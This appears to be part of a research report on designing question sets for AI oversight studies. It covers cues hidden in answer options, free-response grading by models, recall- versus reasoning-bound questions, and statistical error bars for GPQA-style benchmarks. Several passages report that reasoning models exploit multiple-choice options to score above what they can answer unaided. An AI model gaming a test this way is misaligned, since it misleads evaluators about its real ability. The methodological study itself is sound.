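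The formula assumes that people either know an answer or pick at random. Partial knowledge makes its estimate too high. Non-experts who never know the answer but can always rule out one distractor will score 33%, which the formula converts to knowing 11% of the answers. GPQA's non-experts may therefore have known hardly any answers outright. Tempting distractors make the estimate too low. Someone who knows 20% of the answers, and is drawn to distractors so often that she gets only 15% of the others right, will score 32%, which the formula converts to 9%.

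Organisers could learn more by asking validators to mark every option they cannot rule out. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) score language models this way, using a method adapted from educational testing. A model gets half a point if it accepts two options and one is correct, and nothing if it rejects the correct option while accepting another.

### Hiding the question

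That paper's main experiment tested how well models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. Four open models, including Llama-2 70B, saw only the options from MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short description continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and set, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. The largest advantage was 33 points, for Llama-2 on HellaSwag.

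The models had probably not memorised the answers. When the researchers showed the question but left the options blank, or put the correct answer in all four places, the models could succeed only by remembering the correct letter, and they almost never beat the baseline. Some of their success came from reconstructing the question. The researchers asked Llama-2 to guess the missing ARC question and then answer it. In 43 cases, it guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the correct option. Of those guesses, 42% had the same meaning as the original question.

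A model trained specifically to find cues can do better. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the options alone and tested it on new questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields 10%. After correction for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%, so the cues helped more on the set with more options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, and they may differ recognisably from the options that people wrote. On SuperGPQA, a larger set built with help from language models, the score was 34%, where guessing yields 10%. GPQA's designers took explicit measures against such cues.

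These scores show that the options contain clues to the answer, but a model that is also given the question may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models. GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC without seeing the questions. The researchers also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote, some of which was shallow. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

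More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or inferred the question. When a model guessed the ARC question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. The researchers conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, since a model that rejects "rabbits eat mice" is using the biology that the exam was meant to test. (Written reasoning may not reflect how a model really chose, and they treat it as soft evidence.)

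This is a fair defence of an exam, but it applies less to sandwiching. If the historian can find the answer by comparing options, her score is weak evidence of how well she judges a model's arguments, even if the comparison was clever. An easy precaution is to show a few strong models only the answer options for each question, and to rewrite the options whenever the models repeatedly pick the right answer.

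### GPQA Diamond without its options

Chandak and colleagues also tested models on GPQA Diamond without the options. Two of the researchers first went through all 198 questions and kept the 126 that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Models then wrote their own answers. The researchers scored these by answer matching, in which a second model reads the question, the answer key and the response, and decides whether the response matches the key.

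Scores on those 126 questions fell by more than 20% across the 17 models tested, and the best models reached 60%. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply in the rankings, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to climb on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. These models are now old, and a newer comparison has higher scores. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, reports results for 11 models that answered Diamond questions in both formats.

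*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) made the same comparison outside science, testing six models on 150 questions about one day's news, with five options per question. The third column of the table shows the scores from the second column after the correction for guessing.

| | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% |
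| GPQA Diamond, best model | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| News questions, six models | 87% | 84% | 70% to 71% |

Guessing could explain 11 of the 15 points that the average model lost on GPQA Diamond when the answer options were removed, but only 3 of the 14 points between the best multiple-choice score and the best free-response score. The guessing formula is therefore least useful for the best models, which are the ones people most want to measure. The rest of the drop could come from models no longer being able to rule out options or check them by working backwards, or from strict grading and questions that became ambiguous without their options. It isn't possible to distinguish these causes from the scores alone.

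Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested one of the explanations by changing when the options appeared. Across 27 models and 15 sets, including GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-response ability if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them did much better than they did in free response. Raman and colleagues measure this advantage by rearranging the correction for guessing:

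E = (A_MC − 1/n) − A_FT × (n − 1)/n,

where A_MC is accuracy with options, A_FT is accuracy without them and *n* is the number of options. For the best scores in Chen's comparison, E is about 8 points. Raman and colleagues call this exploitation, though some of it may be legitimate partial knowledge.

Replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct reduced the advantage. The statement was true in one question out of *n*, so a model could no longer assume that one of the other options was right. Making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce the advantage.

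Organisers can use the same order with people. A non-expert validator submits a written answer before seeing the options, then chooses one. Each attempt gives a score in both formats, and the difference shows how much the options helped.

The evidence that format changes rankings is mixed. The six models in the news study kept the same order, even though all of them faced a harder test. With seventeen models rather than six, more have scores close enough to swap places, which may fully explain why the two studies disagree. When a company is choosing between two models with similar scores, the format could still determine which one scores higher.

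### One question in both formats

Chandak and colleagues reproduce an MMLU-Pro question that asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen gas doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. Isothermal means at constant temperature, and reversible means so gradual that the process could run backwards.

A solver who looks up the standard formula gets the entropy change of the gas:

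ΔS = nR ln(V₂/V₁) = 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 ≈ 2.88 J/K,

where *n* is now the number of moles and *R* is the gas constant. But the question asks for the *total* change, which includes the surroundings. In a reversible process the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains, so the answer is 0.

If the question were free-response, the historian could easily find the formula, calculate 2.88 and never suspect a mistake. Google's Gemma 3 27B made this mistake and answered 2.89.

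The multiple-choice version has ten options: −4.8, 2.3, −1.0, 1.5, 3.2, −2.3, 0, 5.0, 4.1 and −3.5. The historian's answer, 2.88, is missing, so she has reason to reread the question. Even without knowing any physics, she has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. If she knows that total entropy never decreases, she can rule out the four negative values and raise that chance to 17%. She may also notice that every option except 0 has a unit after it. Gemma's result was also missing, but it chose 3.2 because that was the closest option.

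### What free response costs

The nitrogen question is easy to grade by hand, since a person can see that "0 J/K", "zero" and "no change" agree. A program that compares text would reject two of them. The numerical rule in Chandak and colleagues' grading instructions allows an error of less than 1%, calculated as the difference between the response and the key divided by their mean, which is undefined when both are 0. A language model will probably accept the answer anyway, which is one reason to use a model as the grader.

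About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the others require an exact answer. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge and had it accept equivalent forms, such as decimals and fractions. They also required short answers that are easy to verify, and some questions specify the form, such as one about a bone in hummingbirds' tails that ends with "Answer with a number." Guessing matters little on such a set, because a person who guessed every multiple-choice question and left the rest blank would score at most about 5%.

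Some multiple-choice questions no longer have a single correct answer when the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues dropped 72 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions because they were too vague without options or had several correct answers. The two researchers who made these decisions were not specialists in all the subjects, so they may have misjudged some questions.

One of HLE's sample questions would have more than one correct answer without its options. It describes a random process on a graph, a network of points joined by lines, and asks which of five classes of graph is "well-behaved" under that process. The right option is the class of all connected non-bipartite graphs. (A graph is bipartite if its points fall into two groups, with lines only between the groups.) But every smaller class within that one is well-behaved too. Without the options, a solver could correctly answer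 "triangles", and a grader comparing that with the key would mark it wrong. The writer could fix the question by asking for the exact condition a graph must meet.

The grader can also make mistakes. Chandak and colleagues tested theirs on competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the answer key. Marks from a multiple-choice version of the same questions reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked correct answers to questions it could not solve without seeing the options. On GPQA Diamond, where people checked the answers, recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

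A model can be a good grader even if it would be a poor overseer, because the grader has the answer key and the overseer doesn't. Using a model to grade therefore need not be circular in research on whether people can rely on models' judgement. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 on the mathematics questions with the key and 0.72 without it. When strong models judged answers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions without the key, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted.

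How strict the grader is still matters on difficult questions. Chen used a panel of five models as graders and counted how many of 79 Diamond questions all 18 tested models had failed. The count was 3 if one grader's approval was enough to mark an answer correct, 10 if a majority had to approve, and 19 if all five did. Some of these questions may also have no single answer once the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. A project that uses model grading should have people check a sample, especially of answers on which graders disagree.

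Cost is less of an obstacle to using free-response questions. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, free response with model grading cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given answer options.

### A wrong answer worth defending

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for different answers and the overseer decides between them. One debater needs a wrong answer to defend, and a multiple-choice question provides one.

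Suppose researchers use the nitrogen question and assign one debater the answer −4.8 J/K. Its opponent only has to point out that total entropy never decreases, which the historian can confirm in any textbook. If the researchers instead assign 2.9 J/K, which isn't among the published options, the debater can show a standard formula and correct arithmetic, and the historian can confirm each step online. To see the error, the historian has to understand that the calculation leaves out the surroundings. The question and correct answer are the same in both debates, but the historian's task is much harder in the second.

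A set with weak distractors will therefore make debate look better than it is. Researchers should report how they chose the wrong answer, and preferably choose one that misled people, such as the distractor that the most validators picked. The model's most frequent wrong answer is also a good choice, since real overseers will have to deal with the mistakes that models make. Specialists should check the key on those questions first, in case the popular "wrong" answer is correct.

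A choice between two answers also raises the guessing baseline to 50%. The correction becomes (p − 0.5)/0.5, or 2p − 1, so an overseer who is right 75% of the time gets 50% after correction. Raw scores from different formats can be close even when the corrected scores are far apart. Unaided overseers scored 57.2% in the 2022 sandwiching experiment (four options) and 55% in the later study by Recchia and colleagues (two options), but these scores become 43% and 10% after correction.

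Debate aside, real overseers rarely receive a list that is sure to contain the right answer. The true-or-false strategy from the 2022 experiment needs such a list. In a more realistic design, the model writes its own answer and the historian accepts or rejects it, so she has no options to compare and any mistakes are the model's own.

### Which format for which purpose

Free response is better for testing what a model or a non-expert can produce without hints. It also makes expert validation more convincing, because two chemists are very unlikely to write the same complicated product by chance, although a shared misconception could lead them both to it.

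Multiple choice is still useful for quickly comparing models whose scores clearly differ, for questions that make sense only as a choice between alternatives, and for debates, which need a fixed pair of answers.

A new project can have both formats if its writers start with free-response questions that have one short answer. Blind validators will then supply wrong answers, and organisers can turn the most common ones into distractors. Some of the sets that Raman and colleagues used similarly took their distractors from the wrong answers of 60 open models. After choosing the distractors, organisers should have one person rewrite all the options in the same style. HellaSwag combined correct answers written by people with distractors written by a model, and in the 2024 experiment it was the set that models answered best without seeing the question.

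## Do the questions test recall or reasoning?

A question, with or without answer options, is recall-bound if it is hard because it requires an obscure fact, and reasoning-bound if it is hard because the steps from known facts to the answer are difficult. With a link to the right page, the historian can check a fact but not a difficult argument.

### A hummingbird's tail and two markers on a graph

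HLE's published sample questions include the one about a bone in hummingbirds' tails. Phan and colleagues give its full text. The bone is a sesamoid, a small bone that sits inside a tendon, and the question asks how many paired tendons it supports. General anatomy doesn't settle the number. Somebody had to dissect the bird and write down the result, and a solver who has never seen that result can only guess. (The answer is probably a small whole number, so a guess has a fair chance.)

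The sample question about a random process on a graph is reasoning-bound. Two markers, 0 and 1, start on points joined by a line. At each step, a coin flip picks one marker, which jumps to a random neighbour of the point where the other marker sits. The question asks for which class of graphs this process always settles into a single long-run pattern in which every placement of the markers is equally likely. The solution has three steps:

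1. **Every move is as likely as its reverse.** Suppose marker 1 stays on a point with *d* neighbours. Marker 0 then jumps from *u* to *v* with probability ½ × 1/*d*, and from *v* back to *u* with the same probability, since *d* depends only on the point that marker 1 occupies. If all placements are equally likely at one step, they therefore remain so at the next.
2. **The markers must be able to reach every placement.** They can't cross between unconnected parts, so the graph has to be connected. It also can't be bipartite. Marker 0 always jumps from one neighbour of a point to another, and in a bipartite graph all of a point's neighbours are on the same side, so the marker would never change sides. In a connected graph that isn't bipartite, a loop with an odd number of points lets the markers swap sides.
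3. **The process must not fall into a repeating cycle.** It can't, because a marker sometimes lands where it already was.

Of the five options, only the class of all connected non-bipartite graphs contains no exceptions. A textbook on random processes has every fact the solution uses, but memory can also mislead. In an ordinary random walk on a connected graph, a walker visits all points equally often only if they all have the same number of neighbours. A student who remembers this may well choose one of the two options limited to such graphs, both of which are wrong.

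### Why expert questions often need both

HLE's rules allow questions that test either recall or reasoning. They may require "knowledge of highly specific topics", including trivia and local customs, but Phan and colleagues say the set emphasises mathematics problems that require deep reasoning.

Some of the other sample questions test both recall and reasoning. One quotes a verse from the Psalms in Hebrew and asks for all the closed syllables (those ending in a consonant sound), according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. The solver has to know what the research found and then apply it to each word.

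One sample chemistry question describes a molecule that rearranges itself in three steps when heated, and asks what type of reaction each step is. A chemist can work this out by counting the electrons that take part and applying a rule about which way the ends of the molecule turn. But the sequence is a well-known textbook example, so another chemist may remember it. The question can therefore test either reasoning or recall, and a correct answer doesn't show which one a person or model used.

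Question writers have good reason to test recall and reasoning together. A physicist with web access will answer a chemistry question that depends on one easily found fact, and will do about as well as a chemist on a pure logic puzzle. A question that links several pieces of specialist knowledge is more likely to separate the chemist from the physicist, because the physicist has to find the facts and also see how they fit together.

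### What does GPQA measure?

Critics argue that GPQA scores, which AI developers often present as a measure of reasoning, reflect specialist knowledge instead. GPQA's non-expert validators were highly skilled, so a physicist who failed a chemistry question presumably reasoned about as well as the chemist who answered it. The chemist succeeded because they knew chemistry. On this view, a high score shows that a model has narrow expertise in several fields at once, which is useful but doesn't prove that it reasons better than people.

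This argument shows that general reasoning ability isn't enough to answer the questions, but they may still require a lot of reasoning, because a question can require both a chemist's knowledge and a long chain of inferences. The non-experts could also search the web for what they didn't know, so their failures suggest that many of the questions need more than one easily found fact, although some of the facts may have been too obscure to find.

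There are two arguments for calling GPQA a reasoning benchmark. The first is based on the questions. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as often combining specialist knowledge with logical reasoning. The quantum computing question, for instance, could be solved by elimination. The second is that many reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, score higher on GPQA when they are allowed to write more. This would be surprising if the questions only tested recall.

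The same paper also mentions earlier studies in which chain-of-thought prompting, where a user asks a model to reason step by step, didn't consistently improve GPQA scores. That result fits the critics' view better, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison that varies how much a capable reasoning model can think, because a prompt doesn't make a model good at reasoning.

### Supplying the missing facts

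A more direct test is to give a model the facts it may be missing and ask the question again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, did this with GPQA. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through each question and then extract general statements of fact from its own working, leaving out any details of the question. They put these statements before the question and gave both to two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

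They also tested versions of the small models that they had trained on worked mathematics problems. This training taught the models to reason at length without teaching them any science. For comparison, each model also received facts extracted from its own working. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | With facts from its own working | With facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
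| Qwen | 34 | 47 |
| Qwen, trained on mathematics | 39 | 54 |
| Llama | 29 | 44 |
| Llama, trained on mathematics | 36 | 54 |

DeepSeek-R1's facts added 13 to 18 points, and the mathematics training added 5 to 10. Each helped even when models already had the other, as one would expect if many of the questions need both knowledge and reasoning. The critics are right that knowledge mattered more for these models, but models with both advantages still got almost half the questions wrong.

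Li and colleagues acknowledge that the facts could help even a model that already knew them, by narrowing its search for a solution. DeepSeek-R1 had picked out a few relevant statements from everything it knew about the subject, and deciding what is relevant is a large part of solving a problem. The gain of 13 to 18 points is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much missing knowledge lowered these models' scores.

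The researchers checked whether the facts revealed the answers. They reviewed the facts extracted from 300 samples of working and found none that did. They also noted that a model's score barely changed when it received facts from its own working, but this check is weak because those facts can't reveal an answer the model never found.

Both models are also small. A much larger model stores more knowledge, so supplying facts would probably help it less. The balance between recall and reasoning could be different again for a person.

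### Letting the same model think longer

Li and colleagues also ran six reasoning models at low and high "reasoning effort", a setting that limits how much a model can write before it answers but doesn't change its knowledge. The table gives the models' GPQA scores in per cent.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63.4 | 73.9 | +10.5 |
| o4-mini | 69.4 | 74.6 | +5.2 |
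| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.8 | 69.0 | +5.2 |
| o3 | 75.4 | 79.9 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 82.4 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1 | 79.5 | −0.6 |

Five of the six models improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't, although its high setting cost almost 12 times as much as its low setting across all the sets in the study. The models did some reasoning even at the low setting, so the table may understate how much reasoning contributes. o3-mini gained 20.3 points on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, and lost 0.4 on the parts of SciEval that the study used. The GPQA result was between these two.

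The gains from longer reasoning are good evidence for the defenders, but thinking longer can also help a model remember facts, so part of the gains may come from better recall. Li and colleagues asked simple questions about the facts that the mathematics-trained Qwen had used on GPQA. The original Qwen answered 72% correctly and the trained one 73%, so the training had evidently not taught the model those facts. Yet in a similar experiment on MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen scored 63.7% when given facts from the trained model's working and 59.0% when given facts from its own. The trained model was better at bringing up relevant facts, even though the original probably knew most of them already.

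The effect also differs between sciences. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that the reasoning models it tested all did more than 25% better on GPQA's physics questions than on its biology and chemistry questions. In biology and chemistry, longer reasoning was not associated with higher accuracy.

One explanation is that the biology and chemistry questions depend more on facts that the models lacked. Another is that chemistry often requires picturing a molecule in three dimensions, a kind of reasoning that writing more text doesn't make easier. Models also tend to write more on questions they are more likely to get wrong, so extra thinking may have helped even though length and accuracy weren't linked.

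These results are for models from early 2025. Artificial Analysis now reports a score of 96.3% on Diamond for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves about seven wrong answers, too few to compare fields reliably.

### Adding a search engine

Models should do better on recall-bound questions when they can look things up, but retrieval can also help on questions that depend little on obscure facts. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a searchable collection of web documents and gave models relevant passages with each question. Relative to the scores without retrieval, accuracy rose by 14% on GPQA and by 19% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

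Obscure facts are unlikely to explain the gain from retrieval on MATH. A retrieved page can also contain a similar problem with a worked solution, which shows a model how to proceed, or even the question itself. A gain from retrieval is therefore poor evidence that a question set mainly tests recall, unless somebody checks what the retrieved pages contained.

The lack of a gain is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed the right page. *ReasonIR* (2025) tested a retrieval system trained for questions that require reasoning. The system raised Qwen2.5-7B's GPQA score by 7.1 points and did better than a commercial web search engine. With the search engine, the same model scored 33.8%, or 36.4% when it rewrote its search queries first. A researcher who tried only the search engine could have concluded that looking things up hardly helps with GPQA.

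The retrieval system also helped less than DeepSeek-R1's facts, which raised the same model's score by 12 points in the study by Li and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the studies may have used different versions of GPQA. Still, a gap is not surprising, since the model has to pick out the relevant sentence from a retrieved passage.

### Asking people to label the difficulty

Specialists can also read a question and label it as testing recall or reasoning. Medical researchers have used such labels most, because exams for doctors contain both kinds of question. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the questions in 11 biomedical sets, including the biology and health parts of GPQA and HLE, and classed only 32.8% as reasoning-heavy.

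One of their knowledge-heavy examples asks which test to run on corneal scrapings from a patient with suspected rabies. A reasoning-heavy example asks for the best treatment for a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with small pupils. The solver has to recognise that the symptoms and the farm machinery suggest pesticide poisoning and then recall the antidote, so even a typical reasoning question depends partly on recall.

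Thapa and colleagues did the sorting with a small language model trained on labelled questions from MedXpertQA, another medical set. It agreed with the existing labels on 81% of 100 test questions, and a medical expert agreed with them on 79%. The small model was therefore about as good as the expert, but neither was especially reliable. If it mislabels 19% of questions in each direction, a set with only 22% reasoning-heavy questions would appear to have the reported 32.8%:

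0.22 × 0.81 + 0.78 × 0.19 ≈ 0.33.

A formula that used only a question's word count reached 72%, so the small model may partly have learned to recognise long descriptions of patients.

Thapa and colleagues describe the labels it was trained on as expert annotations, but *MedXpertQA* (2025) states that GPT-4o assigned them. GPT-4o's instructions were to put "complicated, reasoning-heavy questions" in the reasoning category, which is nearly circular. The labelling prompt for *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, has almost the same wording.

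Li and colleagues labelled models' failures rather than the questions themselves. They searched ten science question sets and collected 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. They compared the two answers for a sample of 80 and attributed 90% of the failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This result follows largely from how they chose the questions, because a model that answers correctly after thinking longer, without any new information, usually had the knowledge already. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about GPQA as a whole.

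Specialists would provide more information by labeling each step of a written solution as a fact to look up or an inference to make. In the mechanic's case, they could mark "these symptoms fit pesticide poisoning" as an inference and "this drug is the antidote" as a fact. Two specialists could then disagree about one step without classifying the entire question differently. However, the labels would apply only to that written solution, and another solver might skip half the steps by remembering the case.

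### What an overseer can check

If a model answers the hummingbird question and links to an anatomical paper, the historian can check the number much as she would check a BrowseComp answer. She has to confirm that the passage is about the right muscle and decide whether to trust the paper, but she doesn't need to be an anatomist.

Thapa and colleagues make the same point about medicine. A doctor can check a fact in a reference work but cannot look up whether a diagnosis weighs each of the patient's symptoms correctly. The historian has the same problem with a chain of chemical reasoning, because she has to judge every step. If she wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, she will accept a correct ten-step argument only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming her mistakes are independent. If she becomes more lenient, she will miss more of the wrong steps.

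A good explanation can sometimes make reasoning easier to check. In the graph question, the model could draw a square with the markers on neighbouring corners and ask the historian to move them according to the rules. She would soon see that marker 0 only reaches two of the four corners, which rules out the class of all connected graphs. Finding such an example takes more skill than checking it. But many chemistry arguments have no test that an outsider can do on paper.

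Weaker models may also be worse overseers when a question depends on reasoning. Thapa and colleagues started models' responses with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the models continue. The accuracy of MedReason, a model trained for medicine, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and across models the drop was larger on reasoning-heavy questions. This suggests that a model is more easily misled when remembering a fact isn't enough to correct the error, though continuing from a wrong answer isn't quite the same as judging another model's argument.

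A single score can hide these differences. Suppose half the questions in a set are recall-bound and half are reasoning-bound. One oversight method requires the model to link a source for every claim, and non-experts who use it score 90% on the recall-bound questions and 40% on the reasoning-bound ones. A second method has another model attack each step, and non-experts who use it score 65% on both halves. Both methods average 65%, but only the second helps much with reasoning. The first method would average 80% and look clearly better if 80% of the questions were recall-bound, but it would average 50% and look clearly worse if only 20% were.

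Researchers should therefore report results for recall questions and reasoning questions separately. To sort the questions, they can ask each writer to list the facts the solution uses, with a source for each. One group of non-experts then tries the questions with web access alone, while another also gets the list of facts, but not the reasoning that connects them. If the list raises accuracy on a question from 30% to 90%, the question mostly tests recall. If accuracy stays near 30%, the difficulty is in the reasoning. A handful of attempts is too few to classify a single question reliably, but researchers can use the writers' lists to make a first grouping, then use the non-experts' average scores on each group to check whether it is roughly right.

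## How much can a few hundred expensive questions show?

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each one is worth about half a percentage point. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, the top three scores in September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third models are about a question and a half apart, and the half presumably comes from averaging several runs. With another 198 questions from the same writers, the three could easily have ranked differently.

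### The error bar on 198 questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a set's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. Researchers want to know the score on the whole pool, and the sample gives an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and it answers *n* independent questions once each, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

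In about 95% of samples, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For 198 questions, this gives:

- At 50% accuracy, SE = √(0.25/198) ≈ 3.6 points, so the 95% interval is about ±7 points.
- At 90% accuracy, SE = √(0.09/198) ≈ 2.1 points, so the interval is about ±4 points.

Halving either interval would take four times as many questions. Scores on parts of the set are much less precise. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the o1 model's Diamond scores by subject. The majority-vote scores are consistent with a split of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. On that split, o1's 68.4% in biology means 13 correct answers out of 19, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 85%.

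That last interval uses the Wilson formula because the usual one works poorly on small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 20 questions in a pilot correctly gets an interval of zero width, even though 20 questions are too few to show that it is perfect. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%.

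Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals, while Miller accepts the usual formula when there are enough questions. The choice makes little difference for the whole of Diamond. For the top score on Vals AI's page, the usual formula gives an interval of 92.6% to 98.4%, and the Wilson method gives 91.6% to 97.6%. For 19 biology questions or a small pilot, the intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend are clearly better.

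Formulas of this kind don't account for wrong answer keys, which bias scores in one direction however many questions there are. The imaginary pool is also only a convenient assumption. Specialists chose what to write and GPQA's organisers then selected from it, so the interval describes how much the score might change with another batch made in the same way, rather than how well the model would do on chemistry in general.

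### What repeated runs reduce

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Miller therefore splits the uncertainty into two parts:

Var(score) = (V_q + V_a/K)/n.

V_q measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, V_a is the average randomness in a single answer, and *K* is the number of answers per question. Increasing *K* reduces the V_a term but doesn't change the V_q term.

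In Miller's example, the model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes V_q = 1/12 and V_a = 1/6. On 198 questions, that gives:

| Answers per question | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 16 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | ±4.0 |

Four runs are worth doing here, and sixteen are only slightly better. Extra runs don't help with a model that always gets the same questions right, because there is no randomness to average out.

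Majority voting also uses repeated runs, but it scores only the model's most common answer to each question. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o averaged 50.6% with single answers and scored 56.1% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The higher score measures what the model can do with 64 attempts, so it isn't a more precise estimate of the single-answer score.

Researchers can't repeat a question with the historian, because she would remember it. They have to recruit more historians.

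### Do developers' own scores hold up?

The research organisation Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores for eight developers' models with scores from its own tests. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral hadn't published one, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
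| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. The result is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test would miss small ones because, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a published score has to be off by 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

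The test is also more lenient than necessary. Epoch's standard errors include the luck of which questions are in the set, but the developers used the same 198 questions, so that luck affects both scores equally. A stricter test would count only the randomness in the answers. The seven self-reported scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of them are higher. That could be chance, or developers may have used slightly more favourable settings.

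Settings can matter much more than this. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a published score of 65%, but Epoch AI ran it 16 times and measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. (The model isn't in the table, which has only one model per developer.) Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't identify them because testers often don't report their prompts. Scoring rules matter too. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because answers in the wrong format received no credit.

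If researchers take the model's unaided score for a sandwiching study from a press release, their baseline could therefore be wrong by ten points, which is as large as many of the gains they hope to find. It is safer to run the model on the study's own questions, with the prompts participants will use.

### How many judgements does an oversight study need?

Suppose researchers want to know whether debate helps historians choose between two answers. One group sees a debate and the other doesn't. If the true accuracies are p₁ without debate and p₂ with it, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is about

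n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

| Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | about 170 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 80% | 90% | about 200 |
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |

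A small project can detect a rise from 50% to 65%, but not one from 80% to 85% unless participants are cheap or each judgement is quick. The number of judgements needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a gain one third as large would need nine times as many if nothing else changed.

The most useful comparison is often the most expensive. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people got 71% right with a model, while the model alone scored 75%. Detecting a difference of that size between independent groups would take about 1,900 judgements in each.

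Extra groups make a study more expensive. A study with separate groups for ordinary search, free chatbot use and the oversight method has three pairwise comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can correct for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold for the most significant result. With three comparisons, meeting that threshold takes about a third more judgements. The library also corrects for every comparison that researchers ran, including any they might prefer not to report.

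### Five judgements on one question

The formula requires independent judgements, which researchers with expensive questions rarely have. Suppose they have 34 questions for the debate group and ask five historians to judge each one. They get 170 judgements, but if a question is confusing, all five historians may get it wrong for the same reason.

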